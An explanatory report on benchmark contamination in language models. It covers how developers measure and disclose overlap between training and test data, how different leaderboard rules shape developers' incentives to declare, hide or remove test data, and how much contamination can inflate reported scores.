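A common method is to look for test items that share a long sequence of words with the training data. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and many developers use 13, following OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduces an open training dataset, describes a version with these steps:

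1. Put all the text in a standard form by converting it to lower case, splitting it into words and removing very common ones such as "the".
2. List every sequence of 13 consecutive words in the test items, leaving out boilerplate such as exam instructions.
3. Delete any sequence that also appears in the benchmark's own training split.
4. Search the training data for the sequences that remain.

The overlap is then the share of test items with at least one match. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a match, the overlap is 5%. Because of the third step, the statistic targets test-set leakage and largely excludes in-domain training.

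A test question might read, "A baker sells 24 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?" It has 23 words, and so 11 sequences of 13 consecutive words if common words are kept. A web page that copies the question will match all 11. If the page has "during the afternoon" instead of "in the afternoon", none match, because all 11 contain the changed word. If the only change is 30 loaves in place of 24, seven still match, although the answer is different.

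Removing common words would deal with "in" and "during", but it would leave only about 12 words, too few for even one sequence. Shorter sequences catch more copies but also more coincidental matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, used sequences of eight.

A single overlap percentage combines leaked test questions with other kinds of matching text. When Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile for text from various benchmarks, they found some real test questions, such as one about normal subgroups from MMLU. They also found stock phrases ("The first line of the input contains a single integer"), quotations from news stories and novels, and the full name of a camera lens.

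### Which total the percentage refers to

Some developers report the share of training documents that match a test, which is very different from the share of test items that match the training data. *FLUX* (2026) reports that 243 of about 62 million documents in another training dataset, or roughly 0.0004%, overlapped with its benchmarks, and calls this negligible. But 117 of the 243 documents contained 322 matches with MMLU. If each match was a different question from MMLU's test split of about 14,000, around 2% of the test overlapped with the dataset. The FLUX team removed the documents before training, so its models did not benefit from these matches.

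*K2-Horizon* likewise gives its highest rate as 0.026% of documents. This rate measures how clean the corpus is, but leaderboard readers need to know how much of the test leaked. One document could contain an entire benchmark and hardly change the rate.

The most useful reports also give the model's score without the overlapping questions. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 95 of the 100 that overlap with its training data, it scores 80% on the full test and 78.3% (705 of 900) on the rest. The drop is only a rough estimate of the effect of leakage, because questions that appear on many web pages may also be easier.

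*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applies this check to a method for selecting training data. The researchers also removed every row of the training data that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark (0.13% of 630 million rows) and trained a new model from scratch. They conclude that contamination can't explain their method's gains. This conclusion is reasonable for exact copies, but the retrained model could still have seen reworded questions.

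Evaluators who can't search the training data can search the public web instead. OpenCompass, a toolkit for testing language models, includes a method that looks up test items with Bing and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It labels each item as clean, as having its question online, or as having both question and answer online, and reports a model's accuracy on each group. A large gap between the groups is supposed to indicate heavy contamination. The labels describe the items, so they are the same for every model, including models whose training data is undisclosed. Widely copied questions may be easier for all models, so a gap much larger than other models' gaps would be better evidence than a gap alone.

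### Why paraphrases and translations escape

A German translation of the baker question would share little with the original except the number 24. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes training data translated into 36 languages, warns that this kind of search can miss translated test items, which can still raise scores. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search misses paraphrases and translations.

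Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many semantic duplicates get past developers' filters. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, using embeddings to find the closest matches and language models to judge which were duplicates. They then applied several developers' published filtering methods to the duplicates.

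| Filtering method | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (shared 13-word sequence) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (shared 50-character string) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 (full method) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full method) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One of its problems is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain. A model trained on such code is learning to program, the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

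Errors by the judges could also have inflated the counts. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample, and the researchers checked 100 candidates per problem in each of five datasets. But a second judge reviewed the accepted pairs, and about a quarter of the Codeforces problems had no duplicates in the final results. False matches therefore can't have been that common in those results.

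To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned models on data containing artificial duplicates of questions from MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. About four items in 10,000 were duplicates, which was the researchers' estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the data. Leaving out overlapping items would therefore not correct such a score, because scores on the remaining items also rise. However, the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the parts of Olmo 3's real training data that they searched, so the experiment shows how duplicates could affect a score but is not evidence that they affected Olmo 3's.

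### What developers have disclosed since 2024

Some developers now describe their filtering in more detail. Zhang and colleagues found no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report released with the model in late 2025) describes a procedure for removing test data. Spiesberger and colleagues could reproduce that procedure. Such a description is useful, but readers can't learn from it how much overlap the filter left.

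*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, goes further. Its developers searched all their training data for items from 208 benchmarks, removed matches for the 18 whose results they report, and published the match rates. For GSM8K and ARC they counted only matches with the test split, so their models could still have trained on the benchmarks' official training data. A reader who wants a zero-shot score in MTEB's sense would also need to know whether they did.

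Large companies as a group have not improved. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its evaluations, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall.

Four of these companies (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer) had passed in the earlier survey. The index assessed newer models: o3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Palmyra X5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The companies may have stopped reporting overlap, or the index's standard may have been higher than that of Zhang and colleagues, who asked only for a minimum. Several researchers worked on both projects, so a misunderstanding about what the companies had published seems less likely.

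### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on benchmark testing, but it puts little pressure on developers to report overlap. The US standards agency NIST released draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

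In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document advises outside evaluators to consider the risk of contamination when they choose a benchmark. It warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, may raise a score, and suggests keeping the questions or answers private. But the guidance is for people using existing benchmarks, who can follow that suggestion only by choosing one that is already private. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help readers who encounter a contaminated score.

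EU rules come closer to requiring developers to report overlap. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Contamination threatens external validity in particular, so a developer could reasonably report overlap to help meet this requirement, but this is not a duty to publish a figure for each benchmark. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary that names a benchmark's training split reveals in-domain training, but if it mentions only a large web crawl, readers still won't know whether the crawl included the test questions.

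NIST has started a programme to test models on data that developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme, announced in July 2026, will first test models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. These tests don't rely on developers' reports, but they cover only the benchmarks that NIST runs itself.

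### The CONDA registry

Researchers can also pool what they know about contamination. For a 2024 workshop called CONDA, Sainz and colleagues set up a public database of contamination reports. A contributor proposes an entry through a pull request, and other people can discuss it before the organisers accept it. Each entry gives:

- the model or training corpus;
- the benchmark dataset;
- the percentage of each split that was contaminated;
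- whether the evidence comes from searching the data or from testing a model's behaviour;
- the evidence itself or the paper that reported it.

The first compilation of contamination reports had 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 42 models and corpora and 91 datasets. About a quarter were negative reports, in which someone looked for contamination and found none. HELM's table had no way to record these. Anything above 0% counts as contamination, so readers should check the percentage before drawing conclusions. Sainz and colleagues also warn that evidence from different methods is hard to compare.

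The number of reports about a model depends more on how closely people have examined it than on how contaminated it is. GPT-3 has the most, with 24, followed by Google's GLaM with 17 and GPT-4 with 16. The developers of all three had published their own searches for overlap. A company that publishes nothing is likely to have few reports about its models, because outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence from the models' behaviour.

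Entries about corpora avoid some of this bias, since one report can apply to every model trained on the same data. The registry has 35 reports for C4, a public collection of web text. One of the datasets found in C4 is XSUM, a set of news articles and summaries that HELM used as a test. T5 and UL2, two of the ten models missing from HELM's table, were both trained on C4. A maintainer could use the registry to label both models for XSUM without asking their developers, although the right label would depend on how much of the test was in the corpus.

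## What each rule rewards developers for doing

Most leaderboard maintainers rely on developers to tell them what a model was trained on, so their rules affect what developers admit as well as how they train. A developer who has trained on a benchmark's data can declare it, say nothing, deny it, or retrain the model without it. The rule determines which of these options has the fewest drawbacks for the developer.

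### Three models under five rules

Suppose a benchmark has 40 datasets, and training on a dataset raises a model's score on it by 10 points. Three equally good models would all score 70 without such training:

- Clean trained on none of the datasets, and its developer has said so.
- Partial trained on four, which its developer has declared. It scores 71.
- Heavy trained on 20, and its developer has disclosed nothing. It scores 75.

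For score replacement, assume that the replacement model scores 65 on every dataset.

| Rule | Clean | Partial | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent removal for known exposure | 2nd, 70 | Removed | 1st, 75, unless someone proves its exposure |
| Default filter that spares undisclosed models | 2nd, 70 | Hidden | 1st, 75 |
| Default filter that hides undisclosed models | 1st, 70 | Hidden | Hidden |
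| Plain label | 3rd, 70, "100% zero-shot" | 2nd, 71, "90% zero-shot" | 1st, 75, "undisclosed" |
| Score replacement | 2nd, 70 | 3rd, 69.5 | 1st, 75 |

Heavy ranks first under four of the five rules. Partial's developer would have done better under three of the rules by disclosing nothing. Partial would have stayed in the table under permanent removal or the filter that keeps undisclosed models, and it would have gained 1.5 points and one place under score replacement. With a plain label, not disclosing would have changed only the label.

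If Partial were retrained without the four datasets, it would return to the table under removal or either filter, and its score would rise by half a point under replacement. Under a plain label, it would lose its lead over Clean. Labelling is the only one of the five rules under which Partial's developer would lose a place by cleaning up the training data.

Only the filter that hides undisclosed models gives Heavy's developer a reason to act. Retraining would return Heavy to the leaderboard with 70 points, but falsely declaring that it trained on none of the datasets would put it first with 75.

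### Why silence should unravel

Economists have an argument that readers can deal with undisclosed models by themselves. It goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's model, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product, so sellers of the best goods disclose their quality. Buyers then think less of the sellers who are still silent, which gives the best of those a reason to disclose too.

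Suppose training on the benchmark has inflated five models' scores by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Readers know these figures but not which model each belongs to. If a developer discloses its model's inflation, readers subtract the true figure from that model's score. They subtract the average inflation of the remaining models from each of the remaining scores.

| Round | Inflation of the silent models | Points readers subtract | Models whose developers gain by disclosing |
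|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | None |

If only the developer of the most inflated model stayed silent, and readers still subtracted the right amount from its score, maintainers would not need to filter undisclosed models, because the label "undisclosed" would be enough to warn readers.

### Why developers stay silent anyway

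In practice, sellers often don't disclose. Why they don't is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. One example is New Zealand's Health Star Rating, a voluntary label for packaged food. Ni Mhurchu, Eyles and Choi (2017), in *Effects of a Voluntary Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling System on Packaged Food Reformulation*, surveyed supermarkets two years after the label began and found it on 807 of 15,357 products, or 5.3%. Shoppers evidently did not assume the worst about unlabelled products, or at least not strongly enough to make manufacturers label them.

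Disclosure can have drawbacks for developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists legitimate reasons for keeping training data private, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but adds that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) warns of serious legal and ethical risks where the data includes private material. Suppose each of the five developers considers disclosure as bad as losing 1.75 points. The developer of the clean model still discloses, to avoid losing 2 points. Readers then subtract 2.5 points from each of the others. The developer of the next-cleanest model would save only 1.5 points by disclosing, which is less than 1.75, so it stays silent, as do the other three.

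A company worried about a copyright lawsuit has the same reason to stay silent about its training data whether or not it trained its model on the benchmark, so readers would be wrong to assume from its silence that it did.

The argument also fails if readers don't discount undisclosed scores at all, as seems to have happened at MTEB. Sorting a table by score doesn't discount them either. Maintainers can build the discount into the ranking so that it applies even if readers ignore the label. GIFT-Eval's maintainers did this in 2025 by listing models marked N/A last.

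*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers weigh them differently, even the maker of a good product may prefer not to reveal its quality, although disclosure is free. This could apply to leaderboards, since models also differ in price, speed and languages, and readers may value these differently, but nobody seems to have tested it there.

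Some developers do not know what is in their data. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, reports that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of these matches are stock questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?", but the researchers found that quality filtering is a likely cause of much of the increase. They hid 35 benchmark questions with answers among almost 100,000 web documents and ran several quality filters on the whole set. The filter behind OLMo-2's data ranked every hidden MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only the top 5% of documents therefore unintentionally makes any leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data.

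Developers who know that their models are contaminated can hide among those who have never checked. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) uses a 1985 economic model by Dye in which this happens. Suppose contamination inflates scores by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, with two models at each level, and only one developer in each pair has checked. The five who haven't checked say nothing, and their models' average inflation is 2 points. Developers who have checked disclose inflation of 0, 1 or 2 points. Those with 3 or 4 points stay silent, because readers subtract only about 2.4 points, the average for the seven undisclosed models, from the score of a model whose developer says nothing.

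Finally, unravelling requires disclosures that readers can believe. If nobody can check a claim, the developer of the worst model can make the same claim as the developer of the best. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which examines what AI vendors tell public agencies, quotes a vendor that described its training data as proprietary, legally collected and "exceeding industry best-practice standards". That answer belongs in the lowest of three grades for disclosure, because the vendor didn't say what the data was.

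Even a specific promise can be hard to check. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and agreed only verbally not to train on it. Readers had no way to check whether OpenAI kept this agreement, though that is not evidence that OpenAI broke it.

### Losing a place or losing the information

The case for filtering rests on what developers want from a leaderboard. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a developer's reward as depending only on rank, since a higher place brings more users and attention. If a label leaves the rank unchanged, a developer whose model gains ten places by training on the benchmark keeps the users and attention those places bring. Weller made a similar case for a strict default at MTEB.

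The case for labelling is that filtering rewards developers for not declaring that a model trained on the test data, because the model then keeps its rank and readers don't learn about the exposure. Users raised this objection to MTEB's first filter, but their complaints don't show how many developers would have withheld the information.

The two arguments are about different choices. One is about how developers train, and the other is about what they say afterwards. The developer of an exposed model has four options, each with a cost:

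- retraining without the data, which costs money and points;
- declaring the exposure, which costs whatever the rule takes away;
- staying silent, which costs whatever the rule or the readers take away from undisclosed models;
- lying, which costs the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

A developer who considers only the drawbacks of each option will retrain without the test data only if declaring the exposure, staying silent and lying would all be worse for it. If the leaderboard only labels exposed models, declaring does the developer little harm, so it keeps the data and readers learn about the exposure. If the maintainers hide models with declared exposure but still show those whose developers disclose nothing, the developer does better by staying silent. If they hide both, lying is probably its best option, unless there is a real chance of being caught.

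A filter can therefore change how developers train only if the maintainers also deter them from lying or staying silent about training on the test data. Weller's strict view would have dealt with silence but not with lying. Maintainers who go by release dates largely avoid both problems.

Developers do not always act on these incentives. Some developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard asked for their own models to be flagged, and many researchers would disclose their data under any rule. But a rule that works only when developers are honest puts the honest ones at a disadvantage.

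### Certifying a model without publishing its data

Weller's suggestion at MTEB, a company's certificate that it had not trained on the benchmark, would remove most of the cost of disclosure.

There is also an economic argument for such a crude statement. *Coarse Grades* shows that a certifier who only passes or fails sellers can inform the public better than one who publishes exact scores, because more sellers take part. Mediocre sellers have a reason to pay for a certificate that groups them with better ones.

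In the five-model example, when disclosing the exact inflation cost 1.75 points, only the clean model's developer disclosed it. Suppose instead that developers can buy, at the same cost, a certificate that their model's inflation is 2 points or less. Readers then subtract each group's average inflation, which is 1 point for certified models and 3.5 for the rest. The certificate saves each of the three qualifying developers 2.5 points, which is more than it costs, so all three buy it. The average error in readers' corrections falls from 0.8 to 0.6 points, although readers no longer learn any model's exact inflation.

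Fewer developers would seek a certificate that ruled out all training on a benchmark, because one declared dataset out of 40 would be enough to fail. Readers might learn more about the field as a whole from a certificate with a looser limit, such as no test data and no more than a tenth of the official training splits.

Someone still has to check the claim. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access that a company could give outside evaluators. At the minimal level, evaluators get only a general description of the training data, including which topics and websites were excluded and which domains were used for fine-tuning. This description, like the summaries the EU requires, would be too general to rule out leaked test questions. Comprehensive access would be more useful, but the company would risk exposing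 how it selects its data.

An auditor could avoid much of this risk by running an agreed search on the company's own computers and publishing only whether each benchmark passed. The results would be only as reliable as the search, and the auditor would have to be sure that the company had supplied all of its data.

Who pays the auditor matters too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that evaluators become less informative when they depend on money from the companies they assess. It compares this with credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, a certifier who wants to maximise profit chooses a design that tells the public less than the one chosen by a regulator who wants to maximise transparency. A leaderboard's maintainers might be better placed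 than the developer to choose the auditor, though they would need funding for the audits.

### What deters a false declaration

*Gaperon* includes a small game that shows what a developer stands to gain or lose by secretly training on benchmark data. Each developer chooses a level of contamination c between 0 and 1 and receives

u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

Here c̄ is the other developers' average level, m is the value of outscoring them, and α is the harm that benchmark data does to the model's general ability. The chance of detection is p(c), the penalty is β, and γ is a fixed cost that applies only if c is above 0.

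Suppose m = 5, α = 1, β = 10 and γ = 0.3, and the chance of detection is c². The best level of contamination is then 0.2, which leaves a developer 0.1 better off than abstaining, whatever the others do. Everyone therefore chooses 0.2, so nobody gains an advantage and each developer ends up with −0.9, compared with 0 if they had all abstained. If the penalty β is doubled to 20, the best positive level falls to 0.1. A developer can then gain at most 0.2 before the fixed cost γ of 0.3, so everyone abstains.

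The researchers argue that developers probably benefit from some contamination under current conditions, because mild contamination is hard to detect reliably and developers value benchmark scores highly. This is their judgement, as they had no measurements of the penalty or the chance of detection. They faced the same choice themselves and decided not to remove benchmark data from their training set, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers might not have removed it either.

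A leaderboard's maintainers can influence both the chance of detecting a false declaration and the penalty for it. If they catch one in ten, then to deter false declarations the penalty has to be more than ten times what the developer would have lost by declaring honestly. Correcting the record isn't nearly enough, because it only puts the developer where an honest one would have been. Removing all of a developer's models for a year might be enough, though it would worry a well-known company more than an anonymous user, who could return under another name.

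Harsh penalties can also discourage disclosure, because a developer who filtered the data carefully but missed a paraphrased test question would face the same penalty as one who lied. Maintainers could ask developers to report which search they ran and what it found, rather than guarantee that the data is clean. An auditor can check whether they ran the search, and developers who reported it honestly would not be penalised if someone later found test questions in the data.

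Testing a model on new data can miss a false declaration. *Gaperon* deliberately trained models on the test sets of many benchmarks, then tested them on four benchmarks it had left out. One version's score on CareQA, a set of medical questions, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%, presumably because some of the training questions were similar. No version did much worse on any of the four. A model can therefore do well on a new test even after training on many other test sets. Another language model rated the *Gaperon* models' stories as somewhat less coherent and original after this training, but a leaderboard of multiple-choice tests would not show that.

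### Leaderboards as games between developers

Chen and colleagues analyse the competition in more detail as a game in which the maintainer chooses how to test the models and developers then decide how much benchmark-specific training to add. Each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training. They ask whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change if the others kept theirs the same.

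The only possible stable outcome is that no developer adds any training. The developer of the weakest model would waste money on extra training unless it moved the model up. If that developer adds none, the developer of the next model has no need to defend its place, and so on up the table. But this outcome is stable only if overtaking the next model always costs more than the extra reward. Otherwise, some developer will overtake another, others will respond, and the competition will never settle.

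Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. The proof depends on rewards and costs that they did not measure for real companies, but the conclusion is plausible where the leading models' scores are a fraction of a point apart.

Maintainers can fine-tune every model on the same data before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed, so that extra preparation adds little. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande. Without the shared training, 18 extra steps (144 examples) were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps, or about 3 million examples. The larger number comes from curves fitted to the results, so it's best read as "very many". This approach doesn't rely on developers to declare what they trained on, so it avoids the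 problem of developers staying silent or lying, for every model that the maintainers can train.

The way a leaderboard combines scores also affects how much a developer gains by training on test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place, using 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The median model needed 13 tasks with a simple average and 22 with the mean win rate, which fev-bench also uses. A near-perfect score on one task can make up for several poor ones in an average, but the win rate ignores how far a model beats the others.

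On a leaderboard with MTEB's label, a model trained on 22 of 24 tasks would have a zero-shot score of 8%, compared with 46% for one trained on 13. MTEB uses a Borda count, which gives the same order as the mean win rate when there are no ties, so a weak model with honest labels could hardly reach the top unnoticed. But Gordienko and colleagues look only at first place, and most of their models started far below it. A developer who wants to move a good model up a few places needs to train on far fewer tasks.

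In the model of developer investment in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), giving a capability more weight in the overall score makes it more worthwhile to improve. The paper also examines how developers' models changed on LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Developers may have been responding to the rankings, but the paper does not claim to show this, and weak areas may simply be easier to improve. If the paper is right about the weights, maintainers could discourage training on a dataset by giving it less weight, without having to find out who had trained on it.

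A filter can also reward developers by creating another ranking to win. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that developers value first place in several rankings, such as the one for open-weight models, and shows that they may then enter a model that has no chance of winning overall. A ranking of zero-shot models gives them another first place to compete for, which may be one reason developers submitted unexposed variants to GIFT-Eval. Their main models kept their places, so the developers had no reason to hide what those models had been trained on.

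### What food labels did to food

There is little direct evidence of how leaderboard labels affect training, but researchers have studied the effect of food labels on recipes for years. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality* reports that after the United States required trans fats on labels in January 2006, manufacturers substantially reformulated their products to reduce or remove the fats. The products stayed on sale, so a label can change products without a filter, at least when every company has to use it.

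The design of the label seems to matter. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviews 26 articles on reformulation. All but one of the articles on interpretative labels, which tell shoppers how to judge the contents, found some effect, while the two on labels without interpretation found none. In one study comparing traffic-light colours with plain guideline amounts, only the foods with traffic lights showed a consistent fall in salt. A zero-shot score of 85% is closer to the plain amounts, since readers have to work out whether it is bad. Two studies of labels without interpretation are limited evidence, but maintainers could easily add a colour to the score.

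Chile has required warnings on foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or energy since 2016. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law* compares popular products from 2013 to 2019 and finds large falls in sugar, salt and energy. Saturated fat changed little, as did pastries and ice cream, which are harder to reformulate. The same law restricted advertising, so the labels may not explain all of the decline. Developers would probably respond similarly to a leaderboard label, dropping a dataset that adds little and keeping one that the model's performance depends on.

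Food and drink manufacturers in Chile and Peru also seem to have replaced some sugar with sweeteners, which those countries' warning labels did not cover, according to *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods*, a study of Mexico's warning labels. In Mexico, where labels also warn about sweeteners, sweetener use fell or did not rise. A model developer can similarly replace a benchmark's training split with synthetic questions of the same kind, which MTEB's formula does not count.

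Another substitute is to test many versions of a model and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called, had let a few companies do this privately. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The comparison with food is weakest on enforcement. A laboratory can buy a packet of biscuits and measure the sugar, but nobody outside the company can measure how much of a benchmark a closed model was trained on. Even for food, the Chilean study, which relied on the manufacturers' own figures, puts compliance with the labelling rules at only about 70% to 80%.

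## What a reader can infer from a score and its label

A leaderboard's label shows how much of the benchmark's data a model trained on, but not how many points that training added to its score. Readers choosing a model can still use the score and label together by working out how many added points would change their choice, then asking whether that many is plausible.

### A worked example

Suppose model A scores 72 on a benchmark of 40 datasets, and its developer trained it on ten of them. Model B scores 70 and was trained on none of them. Each score is an unweighted average across the 40 datasets.

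A's lead of 2 points in the average comes to 80 points summed over the 40 datasets. If training inflated A's results on the ten exposed datasets by 8 points each, it accounts for all 80, and the models are equally good. If the inflation was more than 8 points, B is the better choice for new data. In general:

break-even inflation = A's lead ÷ (A's exposed share − B's exposed share)

The break-even inflation here is 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 points. If B had trained on a tenth of the datasets and gained as much on each as A did, it would rise to 2 ÷ 0.15, or about 13. If the weights were unequal and A's ten datasets made up half the total, 4 points of inflation would cancel A's lead.

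With MTEB's percentage, a reader can calculate how much exposure would have to raise a model's scores on the exposed datasets to account for its lead. A yes-or-no label like GIFT-Eval's doesn't allow this, because a Yes could mean exposure to one dataset or to all of them. On a benchmark of 28 datasets, the gain needed to account for a 2-point lead would be 56 points if one dataset was exposed and 2 points on each dataset if all were.

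If training on the ten datasets also helped A with the other thirty, B could be better even if A's scores on those ten were inflated by less than 8 points. The calculation also assumes that the reader's own data resembles the benchmark as a whole. A company whose documents resemble the datasets A trained on might do better with A, because training on similar documents can help with new ones, though memorising test answers would not.

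### Why readers can't just drop the exposed datasets

Ignoring the exposed datasets and averaging the rest can mislead a reader. The following example has four datasets, and model A trained on the first.

| Dataset | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 88 |
| 2 | 68 | 70 |
| 3 | 64 | 62 |
| 4 | 62 | 60 |
| Average | 72 | 70 |

Dropping dataset 1 from both models' averages gives a fair comparison, with A at 64.7 and B at 64.0. Dataset 1 was A's easiest test and was also easy for B, so dropping it from A's average alone makes A seem much worse than B.

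A reader can compare two models on the datasets neither trained on if the leaderboard lists each model's training datasets. Across a whole table, as on fev-bench, the number of datasets new to every model shrinks as more models are added.

Comparing the models two at a time, on datasets neither trained on, may not produce a ranking either. Suppose there are three datasets and three models, each trained on a different dataset. Each pair of models can then be compared on only one dataset, which is different for each pair, so the first model could beat the second, the second could beat the third, and the third could beat the first.

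### How large the inflation can be

Training on test questions late in a model's development can easily add more than 8 points to its score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. It gained 18 points on the 2025 AIME contest but none on AMC 2023, so the same leak can inflate some scores much more than others.

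Test questions in a model's pre-training data may have little effect on its score unless they are repeated many times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pre-trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped almost to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally contribute.

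The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. Training on even one copy of the test made most models much better at predicting its text but hardly changed their scores. A detection tool that relies on such predictions could therefore correctly report that a model had seen the test, even if this added almost no points to its score. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones among them gained more from the same number of copies.

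Some released models have had much heavier exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking as wrong every question the model had reproduced. Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 1.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 5.0. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last.

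A model might have answered many of the reproduced questions correctly without having seen them, so these losses are not estimates of inflation. ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not reproduce is more informative. The last column of the table gives that accuracy for three benchmarks, calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions reproduced | Original score | Score with reproduced questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
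|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE scored about 5 points lower on these questions than on the whole test, and on OpenBookQA the difference was only about 1 point. The HumanEval result means little because only six problems remain. ERNIE may also have trained on questions it did not reproduce, so the true inflation could be larger. Still, the fall from 91.2% to 17.2% is much larger than any inflation the GSM8K figures can show.

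The evidence from forecasting is mixed. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) examined Amazon's Chronos models, whose training files contain daily rainfall records from some American weather stations but not from others nearby. The models predicted rainfall slightly worse at the stations in the training data than at the others. After adjusting for how hard each station's rainfall was to predict, the researchers concluded that any advantage from training on a station's records was probably below 5–6% of the models' prediction loss.

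They also planted copies of rainfall records in the data for further training. They could detect an effect only after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, and a small version of Salesforce's Moirai showed none after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training data included each day of the records about once. This makes the small effect unsurprising, but the estimate covers only one kind of data, and a study of this size could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

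Aksu and colleagues found a much larger difference between two versions of Moirai, one of which had trained on some of the evaluation data. Meyer and colleagues report that the largest model's average percentage error was 34 percentage points lower with the leak, although only 0.1% of the evaluation data had leaked. The two versions trained on different collections of data, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. A few series may also have had a large influence on the average, because percentage errors can become very large when the true value is close to zero.

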